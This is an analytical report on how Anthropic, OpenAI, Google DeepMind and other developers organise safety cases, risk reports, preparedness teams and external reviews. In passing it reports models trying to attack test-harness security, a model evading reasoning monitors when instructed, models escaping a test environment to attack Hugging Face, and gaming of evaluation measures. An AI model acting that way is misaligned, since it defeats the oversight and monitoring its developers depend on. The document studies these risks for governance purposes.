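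A risk report can therefore reach more than one conclusion. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models, and must explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic defends its decision partly by comparison with competitors, the report must also describe those competitors' models and safeguards. The four parts of a safety case that Buhl and colleagues describe include none of this. The work requires people who can write about markets and public policy as well as filters.

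The policy still uses the language of safety cases, but mostly in its recommendations to the industry. Under these recommendations, a developer "should make a strong argument" that, for example, its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet some of these standards itself but says it cannot commit to the full set alone.

The change also had a practical reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case about misalignment only once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so researchers had to write the argument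 for such models whether or not the company thought they had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February followed two weeks later and was the first under version 3.0. It covered the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff used, and rated the risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research "very low". Anthropic also writes about individual models between reports, as in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview.

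Parts of the reports are still built like safety cases. The February section on sabotage rested on four claims about the model. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the equivalent section has eight, several with numbered sub-claims. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through them one by one. Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would affect a model's behaviour in many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it considers the chance that the problem exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. In symbols,

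R = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ

where p is the chance, h the harm, u the share that gets past the safeguards, and i runs over the three kinds.

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts some of its inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unknown misalignment across many situations has a 1 per cent chance of existing and that safeguards would stop nine tenths of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 0.1, or a thousandth of the full amount. But misalignment that is both widespread and unknown must already have got past Anthropic's tests and monitoring, so there is less reason to trust the safeguards against it. If they stopped only a tenth of the harm, the expected harm would be nine times as large. Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit such harm.

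Many of the eight claims also depend on the first, that the models probably cannot do much in secret, as Anthropic acknowledges. The claims alone implied that the overall risk from misalignment was very low, but Anthropic rated it as low, up from "very low" in February, because it had become less certain.

### How a risk report gets written

Version 3.4 of the RSP took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be current. Under it, each risk report describes the company as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication, so that late changes don't force a rewrite. The report covers every publicly available model, and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. The August report had a coverage date of 15 July and discussed two models that Anthropic did not plan to release widely, one of which was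 somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

The subject experts who draft the report then set out, for each danger, how the harm could happen, what the models can do, which safeguards are running and how much risk remains. They must also review the previous report and explain any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it described. The unfiltered contractor chats that Anthropic disclosed in August are the kind of departure they would need to explain. This requirement gives the drafters a reason to describe safeguards such as filters carefully, because the company must either do what the report says or explain why it didn't.

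Next, colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The drafters may revise the report in response, but the policy does not require them to. They cannot hide an objection, though, because the internal feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the RSO for approval, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. For the August report, Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the section on misalignment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that training can make a model do well on the measures Anthropic uses to judge it. The concern is fair, although a model is an unusual choice to review an argument about whether it can deceive people.

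Staff outside the drafting group can also object if they can read the whole report. Until July 2026, the policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to an unredacted copy. Version 3.4 reduced that group to at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance now gets a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The public version may leave out more, but Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists.

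Outsiders can comment at two points. Before approval, Anthropic will "usually" ask trusted experts for their views, which need not become public. In a formal external review, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They receive a nearly complete report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the RSO will normally have made their decision by then. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust see the report.

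METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed parts of both reports. In the February report, it examined the section on automated research, which took up about five pages, compared with roughly 45 on sabotage. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) published that review in May with an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. The criticism seems to have led to a better argument, but more than two months after the report came out.

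The August reviews took about as long. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, which the formal procedure would not allow, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A second team, with much fuller access to internal data, agreed in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The team also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

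Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this claim on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before it told investors this, Anthropic said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

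Anthropic's next risk report, due by February 2027, may need a formal external review. The policy requires one when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The company has now met the threshold without naming any model that crossed it, and the policy does not make clear whether that is enough to meet the definition. The Trust could settle the matter by requesting a review, a power it has held since April 2026 and had not used for the August report.

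## How did OpenAI staff its safety case and preparedness work?

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Team is its Preparedness team, which MIT professor Aleksander Madry set up in 2023. OpenAI created it some months before the Seoul commitments, so it was not a response to them. At first, the team mainly did measurement. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes its work as identifying, forecasting and quantifying models' most advanced abilities and the catastrophes they might cause. Alignment researchers worked separately on getting models to follow human intent, while platform safety staff wrote usage policies, watched for misuse and acted against offenders.

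The team followed the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework. In the first version, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI promised a scorecard of the risk in each category it tracked, a search for dangers that nobody had listed yet, and a new internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The tracked categories were cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI scored each model with and without its safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was "medium" or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was "high" or lower. A low score thus largely served the purpose that an argument serves in a safety case.

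By 2026 the team was also building safeguards and coordinating those built by others. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, a job advert online in August 2026, describes the team's work as measurement, mitigation and coordination. Coordination meant maintaining the framework, setting targets for safeguards and working with other staff to meet them. In March, OpenAI had advertised for a *Researcher, Loss of Control* (2026) to design safeguards against models that deceive their supervisors or escape their control, and then help stress-test them. Anthropic's Safety Case Specialist of 2024 had a similar pair of tasks.

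OpenAI's better-known safety team of 2023, Superalignment, was set up to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, which is research on making models safer rather than assurance. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to the problem and hoped to solve it within four years (Fortune, 2024), but the team never got the promised computing power. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Leike complained on leaving that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). A former researcher estimated in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August.

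### A post that was often vacant

Preparedness outlasted Superalignment, but its leadership kept changing. Palazzolo first reported, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, that OpenAI had moved Madry to another research role in July 2024. A former senior employee later told the AI newsletter Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

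Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan ran the team day to day. About eight months later, Candela gave up the post to become an intern on a healthcare project at OpenAI, after more than a decade without writing code. He announced the change on LinkedIn in April 2025. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had recently brought all its safety governance together under the SAG, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards.

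OpenAI did not advertise for a successor until December 2025, when it offered $555,000 a year plus shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the role would be "a stressful job", according to *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025). OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, but by August he no longer held the post.

| Period | Head of Preparedness |
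|---|---|
| 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| About March 2025 to February 2026 | No dedicated head |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro |
| Since July 2026 | None named |

The team therefore had a dedicated head for a little under half of the time between Madry's reassignment and December 2026. It kept working during the periods without one. OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026, the month it hired Scandinaro as head, so the team had probably done most of that assessment without him.

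The vacancy notice gave one person responsibility for most of what goes into a safety argument. The head would lead the technical strategy behind the Preparedness Framework and put it into practice. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), this meant developing threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to serious harm), testing capabilities, setting risk thresholds, and determining when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions on its release. Some of this overlaps with the work of the SAG, which the framework makes responsible for approving threat models and judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. Presumably the head would prepare these judgements and the SAG would confirm or change them. The post was in Safety Systems, the department that builds OpenAI's safeguards.

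### The safety cases programme

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) called for more written argument than the first. It abandoned what the company called the "flawed approach" of repeating capability tests on a model with its safeguards on. A model trained to refuse will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge, but its score is little evidence of what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately and in more depth.

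A Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report replaced the scorecard. The Capabilities Report gives the test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen and the safeguards against each, with evidence of how well those safeguards work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations. OpenAI acknowledged that the two reports paralleled those in Anthropic's policy.

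The framework also suggests claims that staff can defend in the Safeguards Report. To argue that malicious users can't do severe harm, staff can claim that these users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Separate claims cover a model that acts harmfully by itself, such as that it lacks the ability to carry out the task alone or has no means of acting on the outside world. Staff must show that one or more claims address every plausible known route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is close to a safety case as Buhl and colleagues describe it, and the framework uses the term "Safeguards case" at one point. The framework doesn't set a numerical limit on the remaining risk.

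Little is public about OpenAI's safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an October 2026 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Jasmine Wang had returned to the company in 2025 and "co-led the safety cases program". OpenAI had dismissed all three the week before. The letter doesn't name any co-leader or say how many people worked on the programme, what they wrote, or who took it over. Wang had previously led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had promised in 2024 to sketch safety cases for future models, so she may have brought the method with her.

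One of OpenAI's job adverts supports the letter. *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, which was online in mid-October 2026, concerns the risk that AI systems will increasingly do the research that improves them. The last of its seven focus areas is "Maintaining and strengthening RSI [recursive self-improvement] safety cases", so OpenAI presumably had such cases already. The company was especially interested in finding kinds of safeguard that it might have missed. The salary was $380,000 to $500,000, compared with $295,000 to $445,000 for the two other research posts. However, most of the job was experimental research, and applicants did not need to have written a safety case before.

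No safety case from the programme appears to be public. The nearest published equivalent is OpenAI's argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although the company did not call it a safety case or mention the programme. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, given the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

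The argument covers the dangers that attackers might use the model and that the model might itself do something unauthorised. In a set of tests in which people try to trick a model into helping with a cyberattack, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Filters and monitoring provide further protection when the model fails to refuse. To test for unauthorised behaviour, OpenAI gave both models the hardest tasks from a hacking test and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

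A reviewer like the one at Larkfield would want to know how such figures lead to the conclusion. Suppose the filters stop 90 per cent of the requests that Astra fails to refuse (an invented figure). The share of attempts that succeed is then 0.085 × 0.1, or 0.85 per cent. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.9915¹⁰⁰, or about 57 per cent, chance of getting at least one useful answer. One answer is rarely enough for a major attack, and monitoring may well catch the attacker before the hundredth attempt. The conclusion depends on these further steps, but the September post gives no figures for them. OpenAI left more detailed results to the system card.

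The evidence on the second danger was also mixed. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had become better at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI relies first on the model's good behaviour and second on monitoring, so these results weaken the argument but do not refute it.

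Other adverts suggest that many people contribute to documents like these without being responsible for the argument. OpenAI's *Model Policy, Frontier Cyber Risk* lists system cards and safety reports among a policy specialist's duties. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety*, which pays $162,000 to $240,000, is for someone who tracks each launch's risks, safeguards and decision points from early planning to the review afterwards. OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety & Safeguards* is a similar post outside Safety Systems. Anthropic offered more money to the person coordinating its risk reports, and expected them to push back on weak arguments. OpenAI's programme manager would make sure that every risk had been dealt with, but the duties don't include judging whether the reasoning is sound. Challenging a finished argument is not the main job in any of these posts.

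### The reorganisation of 2026

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, told staff that he was leaving. His departure followed a merger of safety and research under a single vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The vice-president was Mia Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment. According to Zeff in Wired, Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems and reported to Glaese. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in a memo that safety work had become harder to coordinate because the company was training models much faster and releasing them at much shorter intervals. He wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches.

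The dispute over Preparedness began a month later, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in separate teams. OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining process" before its expected share listing. The report attracted attention partly because OpenAI had disclosed weeks earlier that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) counted Preparedness as the third safety group that OpenAI had dismantled, after Superalignment and a team that advised on readiness for artificial general intelligence. That count left out the seven-person mission alignment team, which Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* had reported on in February.

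On 18 August OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said the Preparedness team still existed and the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its first version of the story and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head. The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its article but left the rest unchanged, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

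The two accounts agree that Scandinaro is no longer head of Preparedness, although he remains at OpenAI and works on self-improving AI. They also agree that different senior people lead the work on different dangers, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. They differ on whether those leaders still belong to one team or now work inside several others. That distinction was unclear before 2026, since OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work.

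OpenAI's job adverts are weak evidence for its own account. The October advert for self-improvement research still included the line "Preparedness is hiring", though companies often reuse old text. Its description of the team differs in one respect from the one in the advert online in August. The August advert made the team responsible for safeguards against both misuse and misalignment, and for security measures. The October advert mentions only misalignment, in a sentence that no longer quite makes sense, as if someone had deleted words from it. OpenAI may just have been fitting the text to the job, but the edit would also make sense if Preparedness had survived with a narrower remit while other teams took over misuse and security.

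Evaluators who move into research and product teams learn about a new model earlier, know it better and can get a fault fixed by talking to a colleague. The Next Web pointed out that a separate risk team may write warnings that nobody acts on. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes another team that already combined the two kinds of work, training AI agents to act more safely and measuring how safe they are.

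The main drawback is that testers lose independence when they join the people who build the model. They move from the second line to the first, and their manager has a launch date to meet. This is a problem whichever account of August is right. In July, at least, Jain's reporting line ran through Glaese, who was responsible for research as well as safety. In the European Code's model arrangement, the risk executive does not also run research. OpenAI, which signed the Code, may have someone else in that role, or may argue that a different structure suits it.

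Dividing the work by subject also makes it easier to miss dangers that involve more than one. In an example from OpenAI's framework, a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get round the company's monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. The person in charge of biology would then be relying on safeguards that only the cybersecurity leader knew to be weak. On OpenAI's account, Jain is in a position to notice this, but it is less clear who would if the leaders are scattered among other teams.

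The work continued after July. OpenAI tested Astra, judged that it had reached the Critical threshold, and delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening the safeguards. This is good evidence that OpenAI still had capable evaluators in August, but it doesn't show which team they belonged to.

### Who sits on the Safety Advisory Group?

These teams' reports go to the SAG. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes it as a group of "internal safety leaders" from different parts of the company. The framework itself refers only to "OpenAI leaders", which could include people who run products. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members and the chair. Members serve renewable one-year terms, and the chair is supposed to rotate.

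OpenAI did not name the group's members in the framework. The only publicly known member is Sandhini Agarwal, who by mid-April 2025 had been at the company for five years and had chaired the group for about two months. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Agarwal effectively ran all of OpenAI's safety governance, including deciding which safeguards were necessary. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). If the one-year terms applied to the chair, someone else may have taken over by then, but OpenAI does not seem to have announced a successor. Without the members' names, outsiders cannot tell whether the person who built a safeguard also sits on the group that reviews it.

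The framework gives the SAG a long list of work.

| What reaches the SAG | What the SAG does with it |
|---|---|
| Threat models | Reviews and approves them |
| Capabilities Reports | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper research |
| Safeguards Reports | Judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and recommends what to do |
| Reviews of less well understood risks, such as models that deliberately do badly on tests | Considers whether OpenAI should change its practices or its framework |
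| Models that the framework may or may not cover | Decides whether it applies |
| Proposed changes to the framework | Reviews them and makes a recommendation |

The SAG probably spends most of its time on the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any AI agent (including one used only by staff) that substantially advances what such systems can do, and any change in how people can use an existing model that makes its earlier reports out of date. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent system cards, addenda and similar documents. Some, such as a card for an image classifier, probably did not need the SAG's attention. Others covered updates to models that OpenAI had released only weeks before.

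To keep this workload manageable, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and reserves slower studies, such as laboratory trials or work with outside experts, for cases where the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the staff want more evidence. It also expects most releases to reuse safeguards it has already assessed. The SAG can fast-track urgent reports and ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence.

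It is hard to judge whether the SAG's members have enough time for all this, because OpenAI does not appear to publish how often the group meets, how long it spends on a report or how many reports it sends back for more work. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation on a model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, which a company spokesperson said was not a "very fair" description. Chen confirmed in a July 2026 memo that release cycles had since become much shorter.

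## What did Google DeepMind and other developers build?

Google DeepMind's policy calls for safety cases more plainly than Anthropic's or OpenAI's now does. The company first published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. Version 3.1 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026) requires a safety case when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for a capability threshold that concerns severe harm. For misuse risks, the requirement applies before external release. For models that could speed up or automate AI research, the requirement also applies before high-risk use inside Google.

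Version 3.1 of the framework added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches only a tracked level gets an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case. Whoever decides which threshold a model has reached also decides whether anyone has to write a safety case, and the definitions leave a lot to judgement. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the critical level if it can help attackers with low to medium resources, "in reference scenarios", enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The framework doesn't list the scenarios or give a number for "severe".

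Google may also conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk if a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic's risk reports allow a similar comparison.

### Who does what at Google DeepMind?

Google's job adverts from 2026 describe four kinds of frontier safety work. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026), posted in July, is for an engineer to find new ways to measure a model's risk before and after Google adds safeguards. The engineer would look for new routes to harm, including through cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research, and would choose the studies that reveal most for the time and computing power they take. The salary was $174,000 to $253,000, plus a bonus and shares. In April, according to a copy of an earlier advert, Google DeepMind was seeking two such engineers.

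Mitigations staff build defences against misuse. Their goal, according to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), is to "de-risk model launches". They train Gemini, Google's family of models, to behave safely, and they set up logging and monitoring around it. They also test how well these safeguards work.

The Loss of Control team prepares for AI systems that might persistently pursue goals nobody intended, especially systems that Google uses internally. Its staff monitor AI agents' reasoning and behaviour, decide how to respond to bad signs, and attack their own controls to find weaknesses. According to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026), the team does not expect such controls to replace alignment as AI becomes more intelligent, but considers them important for as long as people can monitor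 AI effectively.

The mitigations and Loss of Control teams belong to the first line because they build safeguards, though both also test what they build. A separate measurement by the risk assessment team is a useful check on both teams if it doesn't reuse their figures. It is unclear from the job adverts whether it does. None of the adverts is for a role that mainly involves attacking a finished safety argument.

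### One post that writes the rule and applies it

The fourth kind of work is governance of the framework. Google DeepMind advertised for a frontier safety governance researcher in 2024. Its 2026 post, *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind*, is more senior and involves managing a team. It pays $207,000 to $300,000, or $248,400 to $360,000 with the 20 per cent target bonus, excluding shares. Anthropic offered its Safety Case Specialist a higher salary in 2024.

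The holder has five duties:

- research and write updates to the framework
- model the risks of unprotected models, which includes defining thresholds
- judge whether safeguards have reduced risk enough for Google to develop or release a model
- manage the team and represent the risk assessment programme in governance, including model launches
- write Google's external safety reports

One person therefore leads work on the rule, the assessment against it and the public account of the result. Anthropic divided roughly the same work among several posts. Applicants for the single post need a doctorate (or equivalent experience) in economics, philosophy or a scientific or technical subject, and three years of research on frontier AI safety or governance. The advert doesn't mention auditing experience.

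The three lines model exists partly to stop people from checking their own work. If the holder chooses reference scenarios that leave out a realistic way to make a weapon, the assessment and report will probably leave it out too, unless a separate reviewer notices, as happened at Larkfield. When a model scores close to a threshold shortly before launch, the person who must judge the result may also be tempted to read the threshold generously and to propose a looser one in the next version of the framework.

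Making one person responsible for both drafting thresholds and applying them can be defended. Second-line staff commonly set standards and then monitor whether others meet them, and the person in this post does not build the models or the safeguards. Somebody who has tried to apply a threshold is also likely to write a clearer one, and few people are qualified to do either. A separate body must still find the remaining risk acceptable, and Google (2026) says that a Launch Review forum approves model releases. The holder of the post could also assign the drafting and the assessment to different members of the team.

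Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers governance in one short paragraph, which says Google has clearly defined who is responsible for what but names no posts or committees. An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new section "thin". Version 2.0 was more specific, with examples such as the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no dedicated risk executive and no internal or external audit function in version 3.1.

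Google may have people in an assurance role without naming them, since it signed the European Code, which expects signatories to assign one. Google also reviews, at least once a year, whether its framework suits the risks and whether the company has followed it. The framework doesn't specify who carries out this review. If the governance team does it, that team is reviewing its own work.

### The missing Gemini report

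The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 is a fair test of whether having staff and a framework leads to published assurance. Google already had both, and had issued the second version of the framework that February, but it opened the model to the public as a "preview" without a model card, its name for a system card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) called this an apparent violation of promises made to the US government and at international summits. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* reported that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

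Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, about three weeks after the preview. An AI governance expert told Kahn and Nolan (2025) that it was "meager" and "worrisome". In the card, Google said it would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, after making the family generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. A longer report followed in late June, but British lawmakers still accused the company of a breach of trust in August (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025).

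Google's policy was consistent, since a preview is not a final release, but the public could already use and misuse the model during the preview. Google's staff may have finished their tests before launch and briefed everyone who needed to know, so the delay isn't evidence that they skipped the tests. But outsiders waited about three months for a full account, which came too late to inform early users' decisions to start using the model.

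Google still publishes its fullest reports only for some releases. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that the last "new" flagship model under the framework was Gemini 3.0 Pro, which received a full report. Gemini 3.1 Pro got a model card with a summary. Google also acknowledged "very minor" changes to the model between the final tests and the release, which the card had left out. Such changes may well be harmless, but any argument from test results depends on the released model behaving like the tested one, and readers of the card could not have known that this needed checking.

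Outside testers, including the evaluation company Apollo Research, also examined Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google pays its testers, but the payment doesn't depend on their conclusions. Google publishes its own summary of their findings and has the final say over that summary.

The framework leaves Google free to continue in this way. Its disclosure section covers what Google aims to tell governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that safeguards have not dealt with, but it does not promise to publish a report on each model. The governance job advert is firmer, since it includes writing external reports in the role's duties.

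### How does the AI Safety Index grade developers?

The Index is the broadest comparison of what developers have disclosed. The Future of Life Institute publishes it twice a year, and the July 2026 edition compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June and sent the companies 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew best. They graded the companies against fixed standards rather than ranking them, but each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain.

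The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3 and an F nothing. Google DeepMind received C+, C, C, D, C- and B-, which gives

(2.3 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.7 + 2.7) / 6 = 1.95

The published score is 2.01, presumably because the Index averages the experts' scores before converting them to letters. A 2.01 is a C, the same grade as OpenAI's 2.28. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+.

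These overall grades are a poor guide to assurance because they also depend on watermarking, military work, performance on safety benchmarks, whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until experts agree that it is safe. The grades for safety frameworks are more relevant to assurance, because one of the four indicators in that domain covers who owns the risks, who challenges the owners and who audits them. Anthropic received a B- in this domain, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. These grades should also be read with care, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without having published a framework, partly because the experts gave them credit for having safety teams.

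The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about good ones. Larkfield could have earned a respectable grade for its framework while its contractor tool ran without filters. The Index is good evidence that Google's framework describes no audit function, but it can't establish whether Google has one. The Index also contains errors, such as an appendix that repeats Google's answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenAI's column.

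### What other developers have made public

Meta is more specific than Google about who is responsible. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in effect since April 2026, puts the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the whole evaluation and safeguards process. Wang also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the company's most advanced models. A Director of Alignment and Risk works under Wang and has even wider duties than Google's governance lead. The Director carries out risk assessments, assigns each model a risk level together with Wang, produces the public reports and updates the framework.

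Meta says it uses a "Lines of Defense" model, but the executive who heads its risk process also runs its research, two roles that the European Code's recommended arrangement keeps separate. An internal governance function reviews the company's risk management from time to time, but the Future of Life Institute did not count it as an audit function, and Meta's framework doesn't make clear how independent the function is.

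Meta has promised much fuller reporting than it provided in 2025, when the model card for Llama 4, then its leading model, had about as little detail as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced its new framework, which promises a "preparedness report" with each frontier release, and the first such report, on a model called Muse Spark. Each report must explain how Meta decided that its safeguards were adequate and disclose known problems that could make its tests a poor guide to real use. These requirements cover most of what a safety case needs. California's disclosure law was in force by then, so it may account for some of the improvement.

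xAI, now part of SpaceX, has published much less about its organisation. Its framework of August 2025 provides for "risk owners" but does not establish who decides on a release or who supervises that person. It also allows for the possibility that a model's benefits outweigh a risk that a test has found. The Future of Life Institute reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team, although xAI had not answered its survey. Under the White House Accord, the company has agreed to form one.

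The Index does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three among twelve developers with published frameworks. Amazon's evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite shows that someone at Amazon does the testing and writes up the results.

METR's list contains no Chinese developer. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have instead signed a Chinese industry commitment that asks each company to appoint a leader for AI safety and security and set up specialised teams. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center has at least ten technical staff. They work on immediate product safety, such as filters and defences against attempts to bypass them. Z.ai did not commission outside tests of dangerous capabilities before release. At Alibaba, one team works on the safety of the Qwen models and another on security across the company.

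Chinese law requires these companies to register algorithms with the authorities, assess security before deployment and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines and suspension of the service. A formally voluntary national standard sets out how to do the security assessment, and regulators use it to judge compliance. No binding national rule covers the catastrophic risks that Western frameworks address. Chinese developers may therefore employ many people to satisfy regulators without employing anyone to write safety cases.

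In the table, "none" is based on a company's own framework or statement. "Nothing public found" means only that a search found nothing, and "not checked" means that no search was done. The table leaves out job adverts because the companies' vacancies were not searched systematically, so a blank would not show that a company had none. The grades cover only safety frameworks.

| Developer | Published framework | Named owner | Team that writes or reviews safety arguments | Index grade |
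|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, version 3.1 (April 2026) | None in the framework | Yes, for risk assessment and framework governance | C |
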